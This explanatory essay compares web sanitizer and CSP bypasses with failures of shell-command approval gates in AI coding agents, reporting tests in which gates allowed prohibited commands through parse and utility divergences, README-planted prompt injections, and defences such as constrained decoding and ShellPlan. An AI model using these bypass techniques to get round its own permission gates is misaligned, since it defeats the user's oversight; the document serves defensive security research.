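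The attack needs no script. OWASP's *DOM Clobbering Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes it as most relevant where a sanitizer or another defence already blocks scripts. One dangerous target is a variable holding the address from which the page loads more code. If injected markup supplies that address, the page's own script loads code from the wrong place.

The stranger's element is valid HTML, and the same name would be harmless on another page. A list of permitted attributes can't make that distinction, because it can only allow names or forbid them. The Sanitizer API allows them by default, though WHATWG notes that developers can configure it to remove the `id` and `name` attributes. Removing them also breaks links to headings inside the stranger's text. DOMPurify compares names with those already in use on the page. Because it runs as a script in the page, it also checks that nothing has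 replaced the functions it depends on, and returns empty text if something has.

### Script gadgets

*Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web* (Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues, 2017) examines a more general problem. Many websites have scripts that find elements with certain attributes and act on them. For example, a script might find every element with a `tooltip` attribute and show the attribute's text when the reader selects the element. If the script writes that text to `innerHTML`, the browser parses it as markup, although the sanitizer treated it only as the value of a harmless attribute. Lekies and colleagues call site code that can be misused in this way a script gadget.

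Some libraries make this much easier. AngularJS, for example, treats parts of a page as templates and evaluates the expressions in them as small programs, although the browser treats those expressions as ordinary text. The library therefore interprets the stranger's text again after the browser has read it, using rules that the sanitizer never applied. The site's script becomes a confused deputy, using the site's authority to follow a stranger's instructions.

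Lekies and colleagues examined 16 popular JavaScript libraries by hand and found gadgets in almost all of them. *Breaking XSS mitigations via Script Gadgets* (Lekies, Kotowicz and Vela Nava, 2017), a talk about the same work, reported that nine of the 16 had gadgets that worked on markup DOMPurify had approved, and six had gadgets that got past the sanitizer in Google's Closure library. Both sanitizers had parsed the markup correctly and removed everything that could run a script by itself.

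To measure how common gadgets were, the researchers visited the 5,000 most popular websites and the pages they linked to, about 650,000 pages in all. They recorded 4.35 million cases in which a page's code passed text from the page to a function that could turn it into markup or code. Their program then tried to build a working attack for each suspected gadget and confirmed gadgets on 19.88% of the domains. The true share was probably higher, because the program counted only gadgets it could exploit.

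An attacker needs a way to put markup on the page as well as a gadget, and many sites accept no markup from strangers, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of popular websites could have been attacked. But sites usually use a sanitizer because they want to accept strangers' markup, and on those sites a gadget can be enough. The figures are from 2017, and libraries have changed since.

The cause remains, however, and WHATWG states that the Sanitizer API cannot prevent these attacks. Its default list leaves out custom data attributes and template elements, which many libraries look for, but developers still have to examine the libraries they use. A sanitizer's maintainers can't do this for them, because whether an attribute is harmless depends on each site's scripts. If a site's policy is strict, Trusted Types should stop gadgets that pass plain text to `innerHTML` or a similar function, but it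 can't stop a library that interprets expressions itself, because the text never reaches a function that the browser guards.

### Leaks without scripts

A page can also leak information without running a script. Securitum's short example list permits images and their addresses. If a webmail service used that list, a stranger could send a message with an image stored on their own server. When the reader opened the message, the browser would fetch the image, and the stranger would learn from the request that somebody had read the message.

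Heiderich, Niemietz and colleagues showed in a 2012 paper, *Scriptless Attacks*, that much more can leak. They combined style rules with ordinary HTML, fonts and drawings that contained no scripts. A style rule can make the browser fetch a file from another server only when the page meets some condition. The request may reveal something about the page's contents, including parts the stranger did not write. Style rules can therefore do harm even in browsers that no longer run the kind of script that got past MySpace's filter.

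Attackers can also change where a form sends its data, or use styles to imitate part of the site and trick the reader into giving away a password (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, 2016).

Braun's *Composing Sanitizer configurations* explains that the default settings of `setHTML` are also meant to help protect against unexpected styling, spoofing, phishing and redirects. A developer who wants protection only from scripts can supply an empty configuration, and `setHTML` will then remove little else. The standard still classes the function as "safe", because it uses that word for methods whose output runs no script. That is a reasonable promise for a browser to make, but it is much narrower than containment, because a form can send a reader's password to a stranger without running a script.

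Braun's example list for a forum or comment field allows eleven elements for paragraphs, lists, quotations and simple formatting. The list also protects the site from elements that future versions of HTML may add. It excludes images, forms and styles, which leaves few ways to leak data but prevents commenters from posting pictures.

### When permitted hosts serve usable code

A website can also limit the damage from a failed sanitizer by sending the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules about what the page may load and run. If a stranger's script element gets into the page, the browser should refuse to run it. In its traditional form, the policy is an allow list of places, the hosts from which scripts may come, much like a list of network hosts for an agent.

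Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google tested how well such lists worked. They searched a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses on a billion hosts and found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Removing duplicates left 26,011 policies, of which 22,425 were in force and tried to restrict scripts. The researchers classed 2,437 of these as strict because they neither allowed scripts from every host nor allowed every script written into the page itself.

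| Weakness | All policies that restrict scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allows any script written into the page | 87.63% | 0% |
| Allows scripts from any host | 21.48% | 0% |
| Leaves plug-ins such as Flash unrestricted | 9.4% | 14.28% |
| Lists a host that serves code an attacker can use | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Has at least one of these weaknesses | 94.68% | 51.05% |

The 94.68% figure mostly reflects sites that had in effect switched the protection off, perhaps because they would otherwise have had to rewrite large parts of their code. The strict policies are a better test of host lists, and even among these, about two in five listed a host that an attacker could use. Weichselbaum and colleagues treat that share as a minimum because their automated search looked for only a few kinds of usable code.

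The hosts were well known and legitimate, and nine of the 15 most commonly listed belonged to Google. On 12 of the 15, the researchers found content that let an attacker bypass the policy completely, and two more were unsafe if the policy also allowed functions such as `eval`. Some hosts returned data as a script and let the requesting page choose part of that script. Others stored a copy of AngularJS, which an attacker could load as a gadget even if the attacked site did not use it. Browsers also accept almost any file as a script if it follows JavaScript's syntax, so an attacker could also use an error message or an uploaded file.

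This content became dangerous only when another website listed the host that served it. It was not a security flaw on the host itself, so the host's owners had no reason to remove it. Whoever wrote a list would have had to know everything each host served, and keep checking it. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest listed 512. Very short lists were fairly safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts.

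Removing the usable code from the ten most popular hosts would not have helped much. Those ten were enough to defeat 68% of the policies, but other hosts would still have left 66% open. Listing only one folder on a host was not reliable either. To protect users' privacy, browsers ignore the folder after a redirect, so any redirecting page on a listed host could lead to a different folder.

A listed host can also change hands. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that some lists that looked secure contained expired or misspelled domains. An attacker who registers such a domain can then serve scripts that the policy permits, without finding a flaw in any server.

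### Approving a script instead of a place

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing host lists with nonces, random values that the server creates for a single use. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on each script element the developers intended to include, and the browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker who adds a script element can't guess the nonce, so the browser refuses to run that script, even if it comes from a host the site uses. A policy can also contain a hash, a short value calculated from a script's text. The browser then runs a script in the page only if its text produces the same value.

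A nonce shows that the site's developers chose to include a script in a page, which a host list could not show. It does not check what the script contains. Adding a host list to the same policy would undo the benefit, because a script would then need to satisfy only one of the two. But if a site sends the nonce and the host list in separate policies, the browser enforces both. A security team can then limit which hosts developers may use, while the nonce keeps out scripts that no developer added.

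Scripts often load other scripts, and older libraries don't support nonces, so the researchers proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, which lets an approved script pass its approval to scripts it creates. They tried this on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Its host list had needed five major changes in 2015 and had grown to 15 long entries, at least one of which an attacker could still exploit. After the switch to nonces and `strict-dynamic`, the policy had needed no changes by the time the paper was published. The researchers expected nonces to stop a large majority of XSS attacks, based on hundreds of XSS flaws in Google's records.

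Passing on approval can let in scripts that a host list might have stopped. If a stranger can influence the address from which an approved script loads another script, `strict-dynamic` lets the new script run from any host. Attackers can also exploit this rule through gadgets, because gadgets are part of approved scripts and some create new script elements. In the tests by Lekies and colleagues, three of the 16 libraries had gadgets that could defeat host lists, four had gadgets that could defeat nonces, and 13 had gadgets that could defeat policies with `strict-dynamic`. Host lists did best in this comparison, but it left out the code on permitted hosts that attackers could use, which had made host lists fail in practice.

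## Do the command lists of AI agents fail in the same way?

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell. According to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, a manual page for the coding agent Gemini CLI, the shell is the agent's main way to act on its surroundings beyond simple file edits. A single shell tool gives the model access to every program on the machine, including compilers, test suites and git, and lets it combine programs in one line. Without a shell, developers would have to write a separate tool with its own named arguments for each program.

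A call to the shell tool is structured like any other tool call. It has a function name and a field called `command`, which must contain text. But that text is a small program in the shell's language, so a gate that checks only the field's type has almost no information about what the program will do.

### What the shell does with the text

Outside Windows, Gemini CLI passes the text to Bash, a widely used shell. GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, lists what happens next. Bash splits the text into words and operators, groups them into commands, expands some of the words into other words, redirects input and output, and only then starts a program. Here is a harmless example:

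`wc -w "trip notes.txt" draft*.txt > total.txt`

Because of the quotation marks, Bash treats `trip notes.txt` as one file name despite the space. Bash replaces `draft*.txt` with the names of all the files that match it. The `>` sends the output to `total.txt` and erases its previous contents. The program `wc`, which counts words, receives only an option and a list of file names, without the quotation marks, the asterisk or the name `total.txt`.

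This command counts words and also overwrites a file, but a gate that checked only the first word would detect only the counting. Similarly, `echo "Today is $(date)"` prints a sentence, but Bash first runs a second program, `date`, and puts its output into the sentence.

Even a gate that parses all of Bash's grammar cannot always tell from a command's text what will run, because expansion depends on which files are in the folder. Anthropic notes that a pattern with an asterisk could expand into an option that changes what a program does. Claude Code therefore normally asks the user before running `find`, `sort` or other programs with such a pattern if they have options for writing files or starting programs. HTML sanitizers on servers had a similar problem with the `noscript` element.

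Commands often pass through more than one parser. For example, an agent that works on a remote computer may wrap its command in another command that sends it there, where a second shell parses it. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an additional parse when nobody is attacking. They gave models 56 small tasks, such as writing a line full of quotation marks and symbols to a file exactly as given, and ran each reply once directly in Bash and once with an additional parse. The additional parse lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs still reported success. Escaping the text correctly for the second parser removed the whole loss, but to do that a program needs information that there will be a second parser, and a gate needs the same information.

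### Comparing the verdict with the effect

Li tested the gates of eight coding agents in November 2026: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex. All eight parse a command to decide whether to allow it and then pass the original text to a shell.

Li's testing program, ParseGap, gives each command to the agent's unmodified gate and records the gate's decision. It separately runs the command in Bash, in an isolated container without a network connection, and records its effects, meaning which programs start and which files change. These effects can depend on the machine's files and the settings that programs inherit. The gate fails if it allows a command whose effects include something the policy prohibits. Klein and Johns judged HTML sanitizers by their effects in much the same way.

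The strictest policy in the tests allowed only reading. It listed 18 programs for inspecting files, six git commands that display information, and restricted forms of two more programs. Making a lasting change to a file or starting an unlisted program counted as a violation. Reading a secret file did not, so the results leave out leaks like the one in the vendor case.

Li assembled 4,174 commands that ParseGap had confirmed to have a prohibited effect. They included 33 attacks from published security advisories, 405 combinations of shell grammar, and 55 cases based on the manuals of permitted programs. Li also used 161 harmless commands to measure how often each gate held up ordinary work.

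| Agent | Published attacks allowed (of 33) | Grammar tests allowed | Permitted-program tests allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 21 | 54.6% | 47 | 1.9% |
| Cline | 21 | 44.0% | 44 | not comparable |
| Roo Code | 17 | 55.8% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4.0% | 41 | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 10 | 3.7% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Codex | 7 | 3.0% | 39 | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 1.5% | 20 | 17.4% |
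| Continue | 2 | 3.7% | 9 | 11.2% |

These rates are for commands chosen to defeat gates, so they do not show what share of an agent's everyday commands would cause trouble. The rates in the first column are still concerning, because anyone could have looked those attacks up.

Li traced the failures of all eight agents to 17 causes. Seven were parsing errors, and five came from what permitted programs do with their arguments, settings and output. One was a mistake in the order of the rules, and two were default settings that let commands run when no user is present. The last two were a classifier that missed dangerous commands and an allow rule in Codex that also switched off the sandbox.

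### When the gate and the shell see different commands

Li uses the term "parse divergence" for cases where the gate allows a command because it parses the command differently from Bash, either in where the command ends or in which words it contains. Similar parser differentials let scripts past HTML sanitizers.

One of these errors was in tree-sitter-bash, a parsing library that several of the agents use. The versions built into Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI could parse a second command as part of the text that a first, permitted command would print, but Bash ran both commands. Neither agent's deny rules could block the second command, because it was missing from the list that the gate checked. Li reported the flaw on 22 November 2026 and withheld the text that triggers it while the developers work on a fix. DOMPurify had similar problems with jsdom, the parser it uses on servers.

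Other gates had flaws of their own. Roo Code's gate replaced some parts of a command with placeholders, and Cline's used text patterns to mask parts of the command. In both cases, something that Bash would run could disappear before the gate applied its rules.

Qwen Code's gate correctly detected when one command was nested inside another and returned "ask", so that the user would be prompted. Its main failure was in a later step, which changed "ask" to "allow" if the user had an allow rule for the outer command, without checking the inner one. The step thus bypassed a check that the developers had meant to be mandatory. Li attributes Qwen Code's high score on the published attacks to this mistake.

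Careful parsing helps. Codex's gate matches its allow rules only against commands made of plain words and a few joining operators, and it let through 3.0% of the grammar tests. Four other agents let through 4% or less, while the three weakest let through about half. But Codex allowed 39 of the 55 tests that used only permitted programs.

### When a permitted program does more than its name suggests

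Those 55 tests check for what Li calls utility divergences, named after the small programs, or utilities, that shell commands run. In these cases, the gate and Bash interpret the command the same way, but the permitted program does something harmful with it.

Many programs that people use to look at files can also change them. A program that sorts lines can save the result to a file, and a program that searches files can first pass each one through another program. Some programs also take instructions from settings placed in front of the command. These are all documented features, so the error is in the command list, not in Bash or the program. The list permits the program by name on the assumption that it only reads.

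Every gate made this mistake in some of the 55 tests, from nine in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. In 18 of the tests, the permitted program started another program. This is usually worse than writing one file, because the second program may do anything the user can. Mistral Vibe allowed seven of these 18, and six other agents allowed between eight and 16. Mistral Vibe's developers had anticipated the problem and written special checks for 15 programs, but the gate still allowed 20 of the 55 tests.

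A perfect parser would not have prevented any of these failures. The closest parallel on the web is the script gadget rather than mutation XSS. With a gadget, the sanitizer and the browser parse the page the same way, but one of the site's own scripts interprets a harmless-looking attribute in a way the sanitizer doesn't account for. A shell command can go wrong in the same way when the program it starts interprets its own arguments.

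The two kinds of error also occur in different proportions. Most of the sanitizer bypasses that Klein and Johns found were misreadings, but among the better-built agent gates, misreadings are fairly rare and overly broad entries are common. The difference comes partly from the tests, since Klein and Johns were looking for misreadings while Li tested for both. It also reflects how people write these lists. In Gemini CLI, for instance, an entry for `git` allows every command that begins with that word.

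Li also replayed commands from 60 recorded runs in which agents had worked on ordinary programming problems, with no attacker involved. Codex's gate allowed 342 of these commands under the read-only policy. Four of them changed a file, not counting accepted side effects such as git updating its own index. Roo Code and Gemini CLI each allowed four commands that broke the policy, out of about 350, so the rate in all three agents was about one in a hundred. All of these commands used the same text-editing program, and an explicit deny rule would have stopped them. In OpenCode, 64 of the 542 allowed commands broke the policy, or about one in eight, mostly because it did not check where commands sent their output.

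### Trials with complete agents

A gate's mistake has no effect until a model proposes the command. Li therefore ran the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and directly asked the models to run commands that had passed the gates in the earlier tests. Seven of the agents had rules meant to prevent the result. Under those rules, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 24 of 33 with DeepSeek. In control trials, the same gates allowed harmless commands and stopped openly forbidden ones, so they were switched on and working as designed.

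The gates explain little of DeepSeek's lower figure. In six of its nine misses, the model declined to propose any command. In two more, it wrapped the command in another one, which led Mistral Vibe to ask for approval. Across all 66 trials, the gates blocked only one test command as Li had written it. Qwen Code's rule against editing files stopped that command with both models.

These trials tested whether the failure can happen and don't measure how often it does. Li chose commands that were likely to work and requested them openly, which few attackers could do. In a smaller set of trials, the request came from a README file in the project, as it might in a real prompt injection. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the prohibited effect occurred in all four trials with OpenCode and all five with Roo Code. With DeepSeek, it occurred in two of the four OpenCode trials and one of the five Roo Code trials.

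Containment depends on whether a list can be bypassed at all, but someone deciding whether to use one also needs to know how much harm it prevents. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 23 programming tasks containing planted misleading or malicious material, with various protections on and off. Command allow lists reduced the damage from the attacks and only slightly reduced the amount of work the agents completed. Some attacks still succeeded because the agent could reach the same result through another allowed tool or command.

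### What the advisories record

Public security advisories are the best record of these failures outside the laboratory. Li counted 171 advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents and 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own computers and messaging accounts.

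NVD's *CVE-2025-58764 Detail* describes a typical case, in which a command parsing error let older versions of Claude Code run an untrusted command without the usual approval prompt. To exploit this, an attacker first had to get text into the material that the model was reading. Most users received the fix automatically. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w*, published in February 2026, describes another parsing error in Claude Code, involving the file search program `find`. According to Claude Code's current manual, a general allow rule for `find` no longer covers the options that delete files, write them or run other commands.

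KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German article, describes five advisories that appeared within four days in October 2026. In each case, the software checked something other than what it then ran. Two of the advisories concerned how Mistral Vibe and Roo Code approve commands. Mistral had already released a repaired version, but Roo Code's users will not get one because its developers had ended the project. In November, Li tested a version of Mistral Vibe newer than the repaired one, and it contained the tree-sitter-bash flaw.

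SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarises a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, which found mismatches of this general kind in every agent it covered except Continue.

OpenClaw has the longest record of security advisories. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 advisories from the ten weeks after the end of January 2026 by the part of the system at fault. The layer that decides which commands may run accounted for 77 of them, or 16.4%. The layer that connects OpenClaw's components had 121, and the code that receives messages from chat services had 119. These numbers are high partly because many researchers examined OpenClaw, which gathered more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch. An obscure agent may have no advisories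 because nobody has checked it.

Suwansathit and colleagues looked closely at three command flaws that OpenClaw's developers repaired as separate bugs within a few days in February. The first arose because Bash joins pieces of text that the gate had treated as separate. The second involved a program that contains many smaller programs and picks one based on its first argument, so approving it once could approve far more than the user had seen. The third arose because the gate checked for the full name of a forbidden option but not the shortened forms that the program also accepts.

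All three flaws came from assuming that the text of a command determines what the command is. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, that depends on how the shell interprets the text, which program starts, and which options are in force. The gate matched strings, so each repair fixed one mismatch between the text and its meaning without correcting the assumption.

The study also describes a similar failure that doesn't involve shells. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people whose messages the agent will accept. Thirteen advisories concerned lists that identified senders by display name or username, which senders can change, instead of by the permanent ID that the chat service assigns to each account. The repair was easy because the services already provided a reliable identifier, whereas a shell command has no such identifier for the gate to check.

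### Where the comparison with HTML breaks down

One standard defines HTML's elements, a few browser makers implement them, and new elements appear slowly. This is why WHATWG could promise that no setting of `setHTML` will let through markup that runs a script. Nobody could make a similar promise about a shell, because a command can include any program on the machine. Each program has its own options, written by different people, and any update can change them.

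Some programs run other programs. Anthropic warns that allowing a tool that starts commands inside a development environment also allows any command that comes after the tool's name. Other programs run code from the project the agent is working on. For example, a developer who allows a project's test command also allows whatever the project's files define as a test. Even if the gate parses such an entry accurately, the program's name doesn't determine what the command will do.

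A system can at least avoid the second parse, as browsers did with `setHTML`. ShellPlan, Li's proposed replacement for these gates, runs the parsed command directly.

The gate has an advantage over a sanitizer because it can refuse a command or refer it to a person, and the model can often try a simpler one. A webmail service has to show its users something for every message, and it can't ask a security expert about an odd table. Rejecting every message with unusual markup would be safer, but few users would put up with it. Claude Code, for example, splits a compound command into its parts and requires every part to be permitted. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

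Codex, Mistral Vibe and Continue allowed the fewest published attacks, but they also held up between 11% and 23% of the harmless commands (last column of the table). The agents that rarely interrupted their users allowed between 10 and 21 of the 33 attacks.

Letting an agent ask the user for approval makes attacks much less likely to succeed, provided the agent does ask. When Zhu and colleagues turned on the setting that skips approval requests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work, which is why people turn the setting on. Many agents now run unattended, and some stop asking for approval when they do. When OpenCode runs without its interactive interface, it automatically allows commands that its rules would otherwise refer to the user.

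If a user is present, the decision still depends on someone reading the command's text, and Chen and Lin noted that users approve nearly all approval requests. The user has the same difficulty as the gate, but with less time and usually less knowledge of Bash. Someone asked to approve the `wc` command from the beginning of this section might well notice that it counts words but miss that it overwrites `total.txt`.

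## How much can be settled by checking the form of an action?

Many tools take named arguments instead of a line of shell code, which makes calls to them much easier for a gate to check. To move a meeting, for instance, an assistant might call a calendar function with a meeting number, a date and a length in minutes. The function's developer lists the name and type of each argument in a schema. The gate can compare the call with the schema and refuse it if the date is missing or the length is not a number.

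These checks examine an action's form, which is what the gate can read in the call itself. The action's effect is what changes when the software carries it out. A gate that checks form alone can contain an agent only if every call it allows has an acceptable effect.

### Restricting what the model can write

Software can also enforce a schema while the model is writing. A language model writes by calculating how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, then picking one. In constrained generation, the software first rules out every token that would break the schema, so every finished call is well formed. A well-formed call can still send an e-mail to a stranger instead of a colleague.

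Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, restrict the values too. Their system, CoDA, fixes a policy for the user's task before the agent reads anything from outside. If the user wants to send a report to Alice, the policy might allow only the messaging function, with Alice as the only recipient. CoDA uses diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it over many steps. At every step, CoDA finds the tool name and the protected arguments in the draft and rules out tokens that don't fit a permitted value. A name can take several tokens. If CoDA checked each token separately, a list containing "Al-ice" and "B-ob" would also allow "Al-ob", so it stores complete values in a tree.

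Rewording an injected instruction doesn't help an attacker get past this. Even an attacker who knew the policy could only steer the agent among the actions the policy allows. Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some of what the agent reads contains planted instructions. An attacking program had up to 100 attempts at each attack and revised the planted text based on the agent's reactions. The table gives the results for the stronger of the two main models.

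| Kind of task | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Hand-revised policy | Model-written policies | User tasks completed, no policy | Hand-revised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack messages | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Office work | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% |

People revised the policies in the "hand-revised" columns over several rounds, so Cardei and colleagues treat those results as an upper bound. Three language models wrote the other policies in a single attempt, from the user's request and the tool descriptions.

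The banking failures may come from how CoDA treats an argument when it can't work out any permitted value, for example because the account number is in a bill the agent hasn't read yet. In the banking and Slack tests, CoDA leaves the argument unrestricted. In the travel and office tests, it withholds the tool until it has a permitted value. With the weaker model, model-written policies let some attacks through in banking and Slack, but none in travel or office work. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would predict this pattern, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

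### Text inside an argument

CoDA lets the model choose any argument that nobody has marked as sensitive, and the body of a message usually has to stay unrestricted. In one of the published examples, the user asks for a summary of an article in a group channel, and the article's web page contains an instruction to send Alice a link. Alice is a colleague and messaging is an ordinary function, so only the body of the message is harmful. CoDA has a separate rule that limits links in outgoing messages to addresses that come from the user or, in a looser version, from messages the task allows the agent to read. In some office tests, CoDA also stops the agent from copying protected passages word for word. A paraphrase would get past that rule, and Cardei and colleagues leave rules that depend on meaning to future work.

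A person reads the body of a message, but programs process many other free-text arguments. The operating system interprets a file path, a web server interprets a web address, and a database interprets a query. Each program parses the text again, so a parser differential can occur even when the call is well-formed.

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, collects 18 examples of such problems from ordinary software. In one from 2000, a web shop checked that the name of a requested file had the right ending, but the code that opened the file cut the name off earlier and returned a different file. In another, from 2020, two servers simplified the same web address by different rules, so a request that the front server accepted reached something else on the server behind it.

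In a third example, two servers at the software company GitLab parsed a request into the same structure. The front server, which was supposed to filter requests, ignored a line that changed the kind of request, but the server behind it applied that line. Comparing the two parse trees would not have revealed the problem.

The format that carries the arguments can be ambiguous too. Tool calls are often written in JSON, a text format for named values. The JSON standard recommends that each name appear only once but doesn't require it, and when a name is repeated, some parsers use the first value and others the last. If a call to send an email gave the recipient field twice with different addresses, the gate might check one address and the mail program might use the other. A developer can prevent this by parsing the call once and passing the resulting values, rather than the text, to both the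 gate and the tool.

The components must also agree on what each value is for. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) tested a gate that judges actions by their type, targets and other structured fields instead of by shell syntax. Two components produced the same type of action but gave one field different roles, so the gate made opposite decisions about the same request depending on which component had sent it.

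Developers had tried to keep attacks out of SQL, the usual database query language, by searching the text for suspicious patterns. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, instead recommends defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser that accepts nothing else, an approach Patterson had worked on earlier. An agent's developer can often go further and remove the query altogether. For example, a function that takes a customer number and returns that customer's orders doesn't let an attacker supply a query.

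### Running the plan that the gate checked

Coding agents are harder to restrict in this way because people want them to use the shell. Li's ShellPlan lets the model write shell commands but never passes them to a shell. It resembles the browser's `setHTML`, which puts the filtered tree straight into the page.

ShellPlan parses the command once, accepting only part of Bash's grammar, and turns it into a typed plan that records which programs to start, with which words, and where their input and output go. ShellPlan checks this plan and then does Bash's remaining work itself. It replaces patterns such as `draft*.txt` with file names, checks the resulting words again, and has the operating system start each program with exactly those words. If any part of the command is outside the supported grammar or fails a check, ShellPlan refers the whole command to a person.

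The plan for the earlier command, which counted words and saved the result in `total.txt`, contains the program `wc`, an option, some file names and an output file. Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan would refuse to run the command because of the output file, even though `wc` is on the list.

Parsing each command only once was not enough to prevent harmful actions. An early prototype did this and ran exactly the commands it had checked, but it had no rules for the programs' options. It allowed 32 of the 55 tests in which a permitted program does something harmful. Two of the eight commercial and open-source gates that Li tested allowed fewer, even though they parsed every command twice.

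The finished version of ShellPlan has specifications for 20 common programs and six git commands. Each lists the allowed options and how many file names the program may receive, and ShellPlan refers everything else to a person. For example, one program that removes repeated lines writes its output to a second file if given one, so its specification allows only one file name. Mistral Vibe's special checks looked for dangerous arguments instead and missed some.

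### What Li proved about ShellPlan

Li proved two theorems about this design. According to the first, if ShellPlan doesn't approve a command, no part of the command runs. If ShellPlan does approve it, every program it starts is either part of the approved plan or one of ShellPlan's few fixed, read-only checks, and none of the original text reaches a shell. This holds whatever the programs do.

The theorem on effects applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. Those programs then start no other programs, except helpers that the machine's own trusted settings call for. Apart from what those helpers do, the programs change only the output files named in the plan, temporary files from sorting, and git's own index.

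This result assumes that an attacker may control the text the agent reads and the files in the project folder, but not the programs and settings elsewhere on the machine. It also assumes that each program behaves as its specification describes. Other people write and update these programs, so Li had to test this second assumption. In a check of whether 1,213 options take the next word as a value, the final version had no errors, whereas the first version had nine. Line-by-line reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and a review of the final version found one remaining gap in how it protects git's files.

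The theorem doesn't cover leaks, so an approved plan may read a confidential file and add its contents to the model's input.

A gate also cannot check a command that never reaches it. Li found that Codex itself ran a git command at start-up, before the model had proposed anything, and that a setting in an untrusted project could make that command start another program.

### Security gained and work lost

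ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands that Li had used to test the other gates. Li then gave ten models a set of programming tasks, some involving attacks, and compared four arrangements. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that a gate referred to a person didn't run.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Typical delay per task |
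|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| A second language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

In everyday use, ShellPlan would prevent fewer harmless tasks than the fall from 93 to 74 suggests, because four of every ten harmless tasks in the test deliberately asked for shell features it doesn't support. On the other six, which were ordinary tasks, the models completed 49 of 60 with ShellPlan and 53 without protection. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their ordinary tasks with ShellPlan, because they could usually rewrite a refused command. The four smaller models rewrote refused commands successfully much less often, and completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks, down from 33.

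Li also replayed commands from real agent runs. In 48 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%. Codex's gate admitted 73.0%. ShellPlan admitted none of the 108 read-only steps in 12 runs recorded with another agent, OpenHands.

This happened because OpenHands began every command by changing to the project's folder with `cd`. ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`, because it would have to keep track of the current folder. `cd` and a line-numbering program that wasn't on the list accounted for about 90% of the read-only steps that ShellPlan held up in the two sets of runs. Both would be fairly easy to add, so the zero is weak evidence of the approach's limits. But it shows that a strict gate can be useless if its author didn't anticipate the agent's habits.

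### Keeping the input language simple

ShellPlan accepts only part of Bash for a reason Sassaman and colleagues gave in 2011. They treat all the valid inputs to a program as a language and ask how powerful a parser must be to recognise them, an approach called language-theoretic security.

The simplest languages are regular, such as the set of all dates written as eight digits. A parser for them needs only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages add nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. Some are deterministic, which roughly means that a parser can read the text from left to right without guessing. In the most complex languages, an input can be any program, and no general method can predict what it will do.

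Sassaman and colleagues draw two rules from this. First, an input language should be no more complex than its job requires, because an attacker can use any extra computing power in the parser. Second, programs that exchange messages need parsers that behave identically, so the message format should be simple enough for someone to check that the parsers agree. They recommend formats like JSON for nested data, although the duplicate names show that a simple grammar doesn't settle every question of meaning. *CBCL* (2026) applies the same approach to messages between AI agents, with a language that agents can extend as they run.

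People often support the rule about identical parsers with a theorem that equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every pair of these grammars, whether both define the same set of texts. Such a procedure does exist for deterministic context-free grammars.

Ali and Smith point out that this theorem addresses a slightly different problem from the one that matters for security. A gate and a shell can accept exactly the same commands and still build different trees from them. An algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars always build matching trees, even if the grammars are ambiguous. It adds a pair of brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so that the brackets in each text show its tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, and the algorithm can then compare them.

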